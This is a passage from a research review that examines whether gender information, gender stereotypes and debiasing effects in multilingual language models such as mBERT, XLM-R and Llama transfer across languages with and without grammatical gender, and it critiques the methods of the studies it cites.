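Agreement could still account for the private directions. A French biography of a woman contains feminine articles, adjectives and participles, while an English one shows her gender mainly in pronouns and her name. Spanish has the same kind of agreement as French, so if mBERT represented it similarly in both languages, French erasure should have removed more gender from Spanish than English erasure did. But the results were almost identical (82.6% and 82.8%), as they were when Spanish and English erasure were applied to French (94.9% and 95.1%). A shared gender system did not help the probes much either. The French and English probes did equally well in Spanish, and in French the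 English probe did slightly better than the Spanish one. The information that transfers here seems to be about the person rather than about agreement.

The biographies in the three languages also describe different people and cover different sets of professions, with 28 in English, 19 in French and 27 in Spanish. An INLP classifier could partly rely on profession to predict gender, because women and men are unevenly spread across jobs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier can rely on a correlated feature like this even when the activations contain a separate gender feature that would allow perfect accuracy. Removing the classifier's direction then damages information about profession and may leave some gender information in place.

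Some of the private directions probably carry information about profession. French erasure lowered a probe's accuracy at predicting professions in French from 73.0% to 68.2%, and Spanish erasure lowered it in Spanish from 57.8% to 51.8%. Erasure from another language never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, although it removed just as many directions. Profession can't explain the main result, though, because nobody could guess a person's gender from their profession with 97.6% accuracy. Using translations of the same biographies would remove most of the problem.

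The Spanish results need separate treatment because the probe started with only a small advantage over always guessing "man". Its accuracy before erasure was 85.7%, 13 points above that baseline. English erasure lowered it by 2.9 points, which is 22% of the advantage. By the same calculation, English erasure removed 10% of the probe's advantage in French, and French erasure removed 4% in English. So erasure transferred a little, and more to Spanish than the raw accuracies suggest.

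### Readable information may not affect the output

A probe trained after erasure can adapt to whatever information is left, but the model's later layers can't. In the three-coordinate example, English erasure cuts the French woman's score from 2 to 1. A new probe still classifies her correctly every time, but the model may give "elle" a much lower probability. Erasure can therefore change the model's behaviour even when a probe can still recover gender.

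Conversely, a model may not use a feature that a probe can read, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes. The biography experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it used averages of last-layer activations, and mBERT itself never computes those averages.

Measuring behaviour would require a more precise method than INLP. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased grammatical relations, such as subject and object, from BERT's English activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They compared each method with its own control, which removed the same number of random directions.

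| Method | Accuracy after erasing grammar | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94.1% | – |
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Difference between averages | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP removed so many directions that erasing grammar had no visible effect of its own. With the other two methods, erasing grammar clearly did more damage than the random control.

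In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) tested how adding or removing a direction changes a model's output. They studied word translation in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They computed a vector from examples of English words and their French, German or Spanish translations, which makes a model translate without being given examples. Adding a vector from one language pair moved the correct translation up the model's ranking in ten target languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Removing the vector's direction moved the correct translation down, also in other target languages.

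In this experiment, removal transferred too, which goes against a simple version of the prediction about steering. But partial damage, such as a score falling from 2 to 1, can change a ranking without showing up in the accuracy of a new probe. All the vectors also came from translating English words, so the tasks had more in common than English and French biographies do. The result suggests part of the asymmetry comes from how researchers measure success.

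### Newer models

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), the closest repetition on newer models, also found little transfer from English. It used the same kind of biographies with Llama-3.1-8B. Erasure in English left a gender bias score almost unchanged in French and German, while erasure in French or German reduced the score in that language. The erasure method was SAL, which, like LEACE, can make the class averages equal, so INLP's weaknesses can't fully explain the poor transfer. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because this one measured bias rather than the accuracy of a gender probe.

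Studies of unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove particular facts or stereotypes, have produced conflicting results. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning mostly affected only the language in which it was done, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting did transfer across languages in Aya-23. It describes the weights behind a fact as mostly shared across languages, with a smaller part specific to each. Gonen and colleagues propose a similar split for gender, but without a dominant shared part.

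Erasure can also transfer between languages when reading does not. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small models to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The models stored both languages' answers in nearly the same few directions, and removing one language's directions lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. But reading one language's answers with the other's vocabulary gave the right number only 1.1% of the time, barely above chance.

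The two languages shared the same space, but each number had a different position in each language. The equivalent for gender would be a model with one coordinate that is 1 for women and −1 for men in English, and the reverse in French. Erasing that coordinate would remove gender from both languages, but a probe trained on English would predict the wrong gender for every French biography.

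## Do stereotypes in model output follow a language's gender system?

Researchers usually measure a model's gender stereotypes from what it writes. Comparing the results across languages is difficult because a sentence can leave the speaker's gender unspecified in one language but have to specify it in another.

| Language | Sentence | Does it show the speaker's gender? |
|---|---|---|
| English | I am organised. | No |
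| Spanish | Soy organizado. / Soy organizada. | Yes, in the ending of the adjective |
| Finnish | Olen järjestelmällinen. | No |

To test whether a model associates being organised with women, a researcher could give it the Spanish "Soy" ("I am") and compare the probabilities of the feminine "organizada" and the masculine "organizado". In English and Finnish, the sentence is the same for both genders, so the researcher has to indicate the speaker's gender another way, for example by introducing the sentence with "The woman said" or "The man said".

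### Agreement, a masculine default or a stereotype

Suppose the model gives "organizado" a higher probability than "organizada". If the text shows that the speaker is a man, the model is just following Spanish agreement. If the text gives no clue, the model may use the masculine as a default, as Spanish speakers do for people in general, or it may associate being organised with men.

Distinguishing a masculine default from a stereotype takes two test sentences, one with a trait that people associate with women ("organizado") and one with a trait that they associate with men ("duro", "tough"). The table gives the probability of the masculine form in each sentence for three invented models.

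| Model | "Soy organizado" | "Soy duro" | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points |
| C | 70% | 90% | 80% | 20 points |

Model A has a masculine default and no stereotype, model B has a stereotype and no default, and model C has both. A researcher who tested only "organizado" would conclude that C doesn't associate being organised with women, even though C has the same stereotype as B.

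*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) examined which words models use to refer back to a group of people. In English, models mostly kept to the gender of the original expression, with some masculine bias. In German, the masculine bias was strong enough to override every gender-neutral wording in the test. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes research from 2020 which found that most of the bias standard tests measure in languages such as German comes from gender marking on words rather than social stereotypes. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025), which also studies German, calls transferring English bias measures to other languages a key challenge.

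### EuroGEST

EuroGEST, a 2025 benchmark, covers English and 29 other European languages. It builds on an existing set of English sentences about 16 stereotypes, such as that women are neat and men are leaders. The sentences are in the first person and don't show the speaker's gender in English, though many translations do. The developers translated them automatically, filtered the results with software that estimates translation quality, and used rules about word forms to label masculine and feminine versions. Human evaluators found both the translations and the gender labels highly accurate.

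The developers tested 24 models from six families. Across the languages, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong and professional. Stereotypes were stronger in larger models, and training models to follow instructions did not consistently weaken them.

The 30 languages include Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender. The same leading stereotypes appear in these languages as in Spanish or Polish, which suggests that the content of the stereotypes doesn't depend on the gender system. But the translations all come from the same English sentences, so the test could not have found a stereotype that exists only in French, for example. *Is She Even Relevant?* notes that translated datasets often miss such biases.

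The strength of stereotypes is harder to compare across languages. A Spanish score can come from a single adjective ending, while a Finnish score has to come from a phrase like "nainen sanoi" ("the woman said"), and a model may respond to these differently even if its stereotypes are the same. Also, if small models stereotype less because they have learned less, a model might seem fairer in a language it has learned poorly.

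### Does EuroGEST confuse grammar with social gender?

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li tried to separate grammatical gender from semantic gender inside encoders. They object that EuroGEST's labels equate the two, which they argue adds noise to the results in languages with gender agreement.

In EuroGEST, the speaker is a person and the ending of "organizada" agrees with the speaker's gender, so it is reasonable to treat a feminine ending in a first-person sentence as a sign that the speaker is a woman. The objection would be serious if the sentences were about objects, because a model that writes "la mesa está limpia" ("the table is clean") has not shown that it associates cleanliness with women. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translations, likewise restricts the evaluation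 of gender bias to people and other animate beings, whose grammatical gender normally matches their own gender.

The masculine label is harder to interpret, because a masculine ending can also be a default. EuroGEST contains stereotypes about both women and men, so a researcher can cancel out a default that affects both sets equally by comparing them, as in the invented example.

Grammar could still affect individual words. "Organizado" is common in Spanish partly because of the phrase "crimen organizado" ("organised crime"), in which "crimen" is masculine. A model might therefore give "organizado" a higher probability after "Soy" for reasons unrelated to men. Averaging over many sentences reduces this problem, unless the adjectives for one sex's stereotypes accompany masculine nouns more often than the adjectives for the other's. Xiao and Li are right that grammar can add noise, but the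 labels are mostly sound.

### Names in Persian

Persian has no gender agreement, and its pronouns don't show gender either, so Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked models to suggest names instead. Their prompts gave a person's profession or academic field, or a fictional character's taste in colours or sports. Four models answered each of the 96 prompts about 100 times in each language, giving Persian names in Persian and English names in English. Software then classified the names as female or male.

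The models' output was strongly stereotyped in both languages. They gave nurses mostly women's names, but almost never gave women's names to engineers, plumbers or carpenters. In Persian, Gemini 2.0 Flash suggested no women's names for engineering and technology. Kalhor and Bahrak contrast this with UNESCO data that they say show about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran are women. They suggest that the models may be repeating Western stereotypes.

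Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian than in English. Their own index of gender skew gives a different picture:

skew = (1/N) Σ |2pᵢ − 1|

Here pᵢ is the share of women's names for item i, such as a profession, and N is the number of items. The index is 0 if every item gets equal numbers of women's and men's names, and 1 if every item gets names of only one gender. The index was higher in English for three of the four models and higher in Persian for the fourth, Gemini.

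The two findings can both be correct because the index ignores which gender is more common. If women's names make up 30% of the names for a field in Persian and 90% in English, the skew is 0.4 in Persian and 0.8 in English. The English names are further from equality even though the Persian names are more often men's. This fits Kalhor and Bahrak's results for academic fields, where GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 in particular produced more women's names in English.

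The index also can't distinguish a default from a stereotype. A model that gave everyone a man's name would score 1, even though it treated nurses and engineers identically. In Persian, most academic fields got mainly men's names, which shows that a masculine default doesn't require masculine grammar.

Naming customs also affect the comparison. Kalhor and Bahrak point out that English names based on colours tend to be women's names, so a character who likes green might be named "Olive" without any stereotype about who likes green. The software was also less reliable in Persian, where the two tools they used disagreed about 13% of names, compared with 3% in English. The study is therefore only weak evidence that models stereotype people more in Persian than in English, though it is good evidence that they do so in Persian, which has no grammatical gender.

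### Personality ratings in four languages

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, had models answer with numbers, which don't take gender agreement. They told each model that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate 100 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "He/she worries about little things." They tested six models in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, with 400 runs for each sex in each language. None of these languages has grammatical gender beyond pronouns.

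The main results concern emotionality, one of the questionnaire's six traits, which includes fearfulness, anxiety and sentimentality. Choi and colleagues measured the gap between women and men as

d = (mean for women − mean for men) / average standard deviation

The study compared the models with people in 48 countries who had rated their own personalities. The last row of the table gives the figures for the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, with Hong Kong used in place of mainland China.

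| Model | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The models' values range from 0.06 to 2.04. This span of 1.98 is about 2.5 times the span of 0.78 across the human populations of the 48 countries.

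Most of that variation is between models rather than languages. Within each language, the highest and lowest model values differ by at least 1.41, while switching languages changes a model's value by 0.12 to 0.83. The averages over the six models are almost the same in all four languages, at 0.75 for English, 0.71 for Korean, 0.84 for Japanese and 0.71 for Chinese.

For a particular model, though, the language can matter a lot. GPT's gap is nearly twice as large in English as in Korean, and that difference (0.83) exceeds the span across all 48 countries. Claude's gap is larger in Korean than in English. Grammatical gender can't explain either result, because neither language has it. If a model's scores differed this much between English and Spanish, the difference alone would not show that Spanish grammar was the cause.

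Choi and colleagues emphasise that Claude's gap in Korean is five times that of Korean people, while its gap in English is 1.5 times that of Americans. Much of this increase comes from the human gap, which is less than half as large in Korea as in the United States. Claude's own gap is only 37% larger in Korean than in English. GPT's ratio also rises, from 1.8 in English to 2.3 in Korean, even though its gap shrinks by almost half. The ratio is useful for judging how far a model departs from people in each country, but it can't show whether the model stereotypes more in one language than in another.

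The human and model values of d also measure different things. People described themselves, so their standard deviation reflects differences between individuals. The models rated the same anonymous candidate repeatedly, so their standard deviation reflects variation between runs. If the average ratings of women and men differ by 0.2 points, d is 0.4 when the standard deviation is 0.5 and 2 when it is 0.1. A model that answers consistently can therefore have a high d even if the difference in ratings is small. Choi and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they calculated the effect in other ways, but the exact factor of 2.5 is not very meaningful.

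Translation also changed which statements showed the largest gaps. Choi and colleagues ranked the 16 statements about emotionality by the gap in each language and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlations averaged 0.44. For Claude, the correlation was 0.83 between English and Japanese but only 0.26 between English and Korean. Rankings are unreliable for models such as HyperCLOVA X, whose gaps are close to zero, but Claude's gaps are large in every language. The same model can therefore show strong stereotypes about emotionality in two languages but associate them with different behaviour.

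### Stories with the gender removed

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, though only nine of the models produced French outputs. French has grammatical gender, which allows a comparison with the other two languages. In one task, the models chose a label such as "man" or "woman" for an occupation. In the other two tasks, they wrote a story or a news article.

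Feng and colleagues calculated two scores for each occupation, then averaged them:

stereotype = P(expected gender) − P(other gender)

balance = P(woman) − P(man)

These measures distinguish stereotyping from a default to one gender fairly well. Eight of the occupations are stereotypically female and ten are stereotypically male, so a model that made every character a man would have a balance of −1 but a stereotype score of only about 0.11.

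In Chinese, stereotype scores were moderate to high in all three tasks (0.2 to 0.7). In English, they were 0.5 to 0.8 when models chose a label but almost zero in news articles, where most of the identified characters were women. In French, the tasks differed mainly in gender balance. Stories had many more men than women, with balances below −0.4, as a masculine default would produce. But the labels and news articles leaned towards women, so the task can outweigh any default that French grammar creates.

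Feng and colleagues then deleted the main character's name and any words on a list of direct gender terms, and tested whether a probe could still predict the character's gender. The probe used vectors that a separate model, multilingual E5-large, produced from the texts. The table shows the probe's performance before and after the deletion, measured as the probability that it gives a random text about a woman a higher "female" score than a random text about a man. Guessing gives 0.5.

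| Texts | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.999 → 0.634 | 0.998 → 0.994 | 0.994 → 0.674 |
| News | 1.000 → 0.771 | 0.997 → 0.960 | 0.988 → 0.646 |

The deletion removed most of the information about gender from the English and Chinese stories but almost none from the French ones. Feng and colleagues attribute this to agreement. An adjective such as "fatiguée" ("tired", feminine) still shows that the character is a woman after her name and pronouns are gone.

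The English and Chinese results show how much gender information the rest of the text can carry. Some of that information may come from stereotyped content. In one pair of English stories about children who want to be lawyers, the girl holds a pretend trial in her treehouse about her brother stealing cookies, while the boy holds his at a school career day. As with the online biographies, the probe could also have used the occupation. No combination of model and occupation appeared in both the training and test data, but the probe could learn about nurses from one model's stories and apply this to another's.

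The same clues probably exist in French, but agreement hides them. The French score of 0.994 leaves almost no room for stereotypes to improve the prediction, so it can't show how stereotyped French stories are compared with English and Chinese ones. Converting adjectives and participles to a single form, much as Gonen and colleagues did with Italian training text, would make the comparison fairer. If the French score then fell to around 0.65, agreement would explain nearly all of the difference from English and Chinese.

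The experiment also can't show how the 12 models represent gender, because another model read the texts. It does show that a French text can reveal gender in many places at once. Someone who evaluated a debiasing method by checking only names and pronouns would miss most of those places.

### Twenty-four models in six languages

Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, tested 24 models with publicly downloadable weights in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. They examined which gender the models associated with traits such as dominance, weakness and giftedness, with nonbinary people among the possible answers. Traditional stereotypes persisted throughout, though their strength varied by language and model, according to *New Publication in Computational Communication Research* (2026), a summary from Domahidi's university,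 TU Ilmenau. Associations with nonbinary people varied substantially between languages. An analysis of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, indicated that the associations come from the models' parameters rather than from random sampling.

This choice of languages makes it hard to isolate the effect of grammatical gender. English is the only one of the six without grammatical gender beyond pronouns, but it also has far more training text than the others. The three Slavic languages, Russian, Czech and Serbian, offer a better comparison because they all have three genders and mark gender on past-tense verbs. A large difference between them would need another explanation.

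Models can also produce very different outputs under the same gender system. Derner and Batistič's *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* counted references to women and men in stories that a range of models wrote in two other languages with extensive gender agreement. It included only words that refer to people, so the genders of nouns for objects did not affect the totals. The balance varied substantially between models, and some referred to women and men almost equally often, although each language's rules for marking gender are the same for every model.

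## Does debiasing in one language reduce bias in another?

Language models produce the same gender stereotypes in many languages, but most of the data for removing them is in English. Developers would save a lot of work if debiasing a model in English also debiased it in Spanish and Finnish. Researchers report that it does, at least partly, in several experiments. However, it is hard to tell a less biased model from a damaged one, because the usual tests can give both a good score.

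Most of these experiments use translations of CrowS-Pairs, a collection of American English sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things", and the other changes the group, in this case to men. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. An unbiased model should score 50%, so researchers often report the distance from 50%.

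### Five techniques in four languages

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, applied five debiasing techniques to mBERT, each using text in English, French, German or Dutch, then tested the model in all four languages. Two of the techniques involve further training. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to weaken its associations. The other three, INLP, DensRay and SentenceDebias, erase directions from the last layer's representations. SentenceDebias derives its directions from sentences that differ only in words like "he" and "she".

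SentenceDebias worked best, reducing the distance from 50% by an average of 13% across stereotypes about gender, race and religion. The table shows its scores for gender alone.

| Language used for debiasing | English score | French score | German score | Dutch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 50.8% | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| English | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 49.6% |
| French | 47.5% | 46.7% | 50.9% | 49.6% |
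| German | 45.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Dutch | 48.3% | 50.8% | 53.4% | 47.1% |

The English and French scores started so close to 50%, the unbiased score on CrowS-Pairs, that there was little bias to reduce. Debiasing with English text reduced bias in German almost as much as debiasing with German text. This is compatible with the poor transfer of erasure that Gonen and colleagues found, because they measured whether a probe could still detect gender, while CrowS-Pairs measures the model's predictions.

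The scores are imprecise because each comes from about 120 pairs. A model that chose at random would score between 41% and 59% about 95% of the time, so only the original German score is clearly different from guessing.

Further training on English text, by contrast, raised the French gender score from 50.8% to 59.7% with data augmentation and to 60.8% with dropout. Dropout doesn't target gender, so the increase may come from the extra training itself rather than from the words swapped in data augmentation.

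Reusens and colleagues say that English and Dutch lack grammatical gender, and suggest that French and German affect gender debiasing more because they have it. Dutch does have grammatical gender, but its genders are common and neuter. French and German text did bring the German score closer to 50% than Dutch text did, but the largest difference was 3.4 points, or about four pairs.

### Debiasing in a shared space

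In newer models, English debiasing can transfer poorly. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests INLP and SentenceDebias on Aya-expanse-8B, a model trained on 23 languages. It first uses them to erase directions from the model's own activations, then applies them in a compressed space where translations lie close together.

They created this space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. One encoder, shared by all four languages, reduces a sentence's average activation from several thousand numbers to 128. Each language has its own decoder, which turns the 128 numbers back into an activation. For a sentence x and its translation y, training minimises four errors:

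L = L(x → x) + L(y → y) + L(x → y) + L(y → x)

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing each sentence from itself, and the last two are the errors in reconstructing each from its translation. The training data was about 153,000 sentences from TED talks, each in English, French, German and Dutch.

Erasure transfers better when two languages' gender directions are closer, so alignment should help. Training gives translations nearly the same 128 numbers, so the difference between "she" and "he" should be nearly the same in both languages, and erasing the English gender direction should remove most of the French one.

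The table shows the distance from 50% after debiasing with English text, averaged over gender, race and religion.

| Test language | Before | INLP, own activations | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, own activations | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
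| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

Debiasing the model's own activations had little effect outside English, and in German it slightly increased the bias score. Debiasing in the shared space lowered every score, by as much as 64% for INLP in Dutch.

Peng and colleagues attribute this to better alignment, but their evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot. It shows 100 sentences clustering by language in the original activations and overlapping with their translations in the shared space. A constant offset between languages can produce such clusters without affecting the difference between women and men within each language. Measuring the cosine between the English and French gender directions in both spaces would test the explanation directly.

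### A model that guesses looks unbiased

A model that chose at random would still score above zero on this measure, because with 40 pairs per sample its results would differ from 50% by an average of about 6.3 points. Reusens and colleagues appear to have calculated the distance within each sample before averaging. If Peng and colleagues did the same, random choices would give a score of about 6 and seldom more than 9. Five of the eight results in the shared space are below 9.

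Successful debiasing could produce such scores, but so could an autoencoder that lost the information the model needs to compare the two sentences. Passing activations through the autoencoder without erasing anything would distinguish these explanations, but Peng and colleagues don't report this control. If the German score still fell from 11.4 to about 7, compression would be responsible.

The compressed space may also lose information about gender agreement. English "I am tired" has two French translations, "Je suis fatigué" for a man and "Je suis fatiguée" for a woman. To give all three sentences the same 128 numbers, the encoder would have to discard the speaker's gender. The training terms for reconstructing a sentence from itself discourage this, but training has to balance them against the other terms. The gender of "table" is less likely to be lost, because a French decoder can learn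 that the word is always feminine.

Training on averages also creates a problem because an average over a whole sentence doesn't record which word had the feminine ending. A model needs a separate activation for each token to write "la table est verte" ("the table is green") correctly.

Peng and colleagues checked for side effects on three English tasks: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Performance changed by at most 1.3%. These tasks don't use French or German text, so they can't detect agreement errors in those languages.

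The average over three kinds of bias also doesn't show the effect on gender. Peng and colleagues plot gender separately but give no figures for it. In the mBERT experiment, the Dutch score was 31 points from 50% for religion and 6 for gender, so a method that worked only on religion could have lowered the average considerably.

### When the test measures agreement

One German example pair from Peng and colleagues has a grammatical flaw. The English sentences say that Greg or Cynthia was a successful marijuana entrepreneur. The German sentences are "Gregor war ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur" and "Magdalena war ein erfolgreicher Entrepreneur". The second uses a masculine article, adjective and noun for a woman, where a German speaker would normally write "eine erfolgreiche Unternehmerin". The translation also omits the word "marijuana", which changes the stereotype.

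German grammar alone can lead a model to prefer the sentence about Gregor, whatever the model associates with entrepreneurs, and the test counts that preference as bias. The French version avoids this problem because it describes the person as having successfully run a drug business, and none of its words change with the person's gender. The Dutch version uses "ondernemer" ("entrepreneur") in both sentences.

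Both studies used these translations, so the flaw could also have affected the mBERT results, in which German had the highest gender score. Suppose 8 of 40 pairs had this flaw, always with the man in the stereotyped sentence. An unbiased model that followed the grammar in those pairs and chose at random in the other 32 would score 60%, close to the 60.9% for German. Erasing gender could then lower the score to 50% by weakening grammatical agreement, with no effect on stereotypes. It is unclear how many pairs have the flaw, but Reusens and colleagues mention that the model sometimes preferred the generic masculine. Rewriting the German as "Magdalena führte erfolgreich ein Unternehmen" ("Magdalena successfully ran a company") would remove the problem.

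Translation can also shift scores in languages without gender agreement. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares six models in eight languages, and each model has its highest average stereotype score in English. In Hindi, Korean and Swahili, translating the test sentences lowered the scores clearly more than rewording them in English did. Spanish showed no detectable shift of this kind. Hindi has masculine and feminine nouns and Korean has no grammatical gender, so the gender system doesn't explain which scores fell.

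### From English to Russian, Chinese, Indonesian and Thai

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) tested transfer to languages less similar to English. They debiased XLM-R with English Wikipedia text and measured the effect on machine-translated CrowS-Pairs. The table shows how much each technique reduced the paper's bias score, along with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text.

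| Language | Share of web text | Masculine and feminine nouns | Data augmentation | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46% | No | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Russian | 6% | Yes | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Chinese | 4% | No | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.9% | No | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Thai | 0.4% | No | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

The effect of data augmentation follows each language's share of web text exactly, including for Russian. The effect of SentenceDebias follows neither the amount of text nor the gender system. Zhou and Lu conclude that languages may share a bias subspace, the set of directions that SentenceDebias erases.

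Their score makes this conclusion uncertain. It is the average absolute difference between the two sentences' log-probability scores, |PS(s) − PS(s′)|, divided by a typical score for the model. Because the difference is absolute, a preference for the stereotype counts the same as an equally large preference against it. A technique that made all of the model's predictions more alike would also lower the score. This could be why SentenceDebias appeared to work better in Chinese and Thai than in English, the language its directions came from. Erasing random directions as a control would show how much of the reduction is specific to bias.

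The reductions also combine gender with race, nationality and religion, though Zhou and Lu give separate gender scores from before debiasing. They argue that Russian shows stronger gender bias because its nouns, adjectives and verbs mark gender. But Russian had the highest gender score of the five languages in only two of their six models, and the lowest in XLM-R.

### Fine-tuning

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) tested a simpler approach, fine-tuning newer models on 95,000 English sentences in which people had changed someone's gender, race or age. In Llama 3.1, this reduced gender bias in all six languages of a translated StereoSet, the benchmark Yu and Ananiadou used in English. These languages include Spanish, which has grammatical gender, and Turkish, which doesn't, so debiasing in English can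 reduce gender bias in both kinds of language.

Across the models, the training also sharply reduced their ability to answer questions and to continue a text in the same language, and it made their writing less varied. Some of the reduction in bias could therefore come from weaker command of the language. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language where people will use the model, especially if its training data contained little of that language.

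Unlearning stereotypes can also transfer between languages, although other results in *Multilingual Amnesia* showed little transfer. After researchers trained a model in English to give neutral answers such as "Unknown" to questions that invite a stereotype, it gave fewer stereotyped answers in every language tested. The model may have learned to answer "Unknown" more often in general, which would reduce stereotyped answers across languages even if its stereotypes hadn't changed.

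Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, compared debiasing in one language with debiasing in five. They combined data augmentation in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese with prompts that help a model recognise its own biased output. With the best version, the average distance from 50% for gender fell from 4.7 to 2.2 points in mBERT and from 7.0 to 2.0 in XLM-R. They conclude that multilingual debiasing works better, but when they used data augmentation alone in XLM-R, augmentation in a single language left a smaller distance (3.2) than augmentation in all five (4.7).

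### Does the gender system predict what transfers?

The next table sorts the results by whether a language has masculine and feminine nouns. The numbers are distances from 50% before and after debiasing. The results from Peng and colleagues average three kinds of bias, and the others cover only gender bias.

| Experiment | With masculine and feminine nouns | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reusens and colleagues, English SentenceDebias, mBERT | French 0.8 → 0.0, German 10.9 → 1.7 | Dutch 6.3 → 0.4 |
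| Peng and colleagues, English SentenceDebias, shared space | French 16.9 → 9.4, German 11.4 → 6.9 | Dutch 16.1 → 7.8 |
| Liang and colleagues, single-language augmentation, mBERT | German 8.5 → 12.7, Spanish 4.3 → 22.8 | Chinese 2.5 → 0.8, Japanese 3.6 → 3.5 |
| Liang and colleagues, single-language augmentation, XLM-R | German 7.4 → 1.4, Spanish 8.6 → 0.3 | Chinese 8.3 → 4.2, Japanese 3.6 → 7.0 |

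In mBERT, data augmentation made bias much worse in German and Spanish and left it the same or better in Chinese and Japanese. In XLM-R, German and Spanish improved most. Grammar can't explain this reversal by itself, because it is the same in both experiments. It could still have contributed to the mBERT result, since swapping "he" and "she" without changing the adjectives produces ungrammatical Spanish. Liang and colleagues don't say which language the single-language training used, and they trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

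The amount of training data doesn't consistently explain the results either. Neplenbroek and colleagues correlated the reduction in CrowS-Pairs bias with several properties of eight languages. The reduction didn't correlate significantly with similarity to English in syntax, family or location, and it correlated significantly with the amount of web text in only one model. All the languages except Chinese have masculine and feminine nouns, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect of the gender system.

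A similar problem arises with individual neurons. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) identified the 500 neurons that contributed most to biased answers in each of four languages (English, Chinese, German and Filipino). Any two languages shared 6.6% to 30.6% of these neurons, depending on the model and the pair. This is far above chance, since the models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but most of the 500 differed between languages.

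English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs with Filipino shared few. Gamboa and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data. Grammatical gender is unlikely to explain the difference, because none of the three languages sorts nouns into masculine and feminine classes with agreement. However, the Filipino test sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while the others also covered topics such as religion and age. This mismatch could have reduced the overlap even if models represent gender bias identically across the languages.

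Gamboa and colleagues reduced bias by 22% to 85% by switching off bias neurons identified from all four languages together. The largest reduction was in Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell by 10 points. They did not switch off only the neurons identified from English and then measure bias in German, which would have tested transfer directly.

These experiments show no consistent pattern by gender system, but none was designed to find one. Czech and Turkish would make a better comparison because they have roughly similar amounts of text on the web, but Czech has three genders and Turkish has none. Researchers could debias a model in English, then test it in both languages on sentences about gender stereotypes that native speakers wrote. The Czech sentences would have to avoid past-tense verbs and other words that agree with the person's gender. A separate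 test of agreement with nouns for objects would show whether the debiasing had damaged the model's Czech.

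## Do representations of other values transfer across languages?

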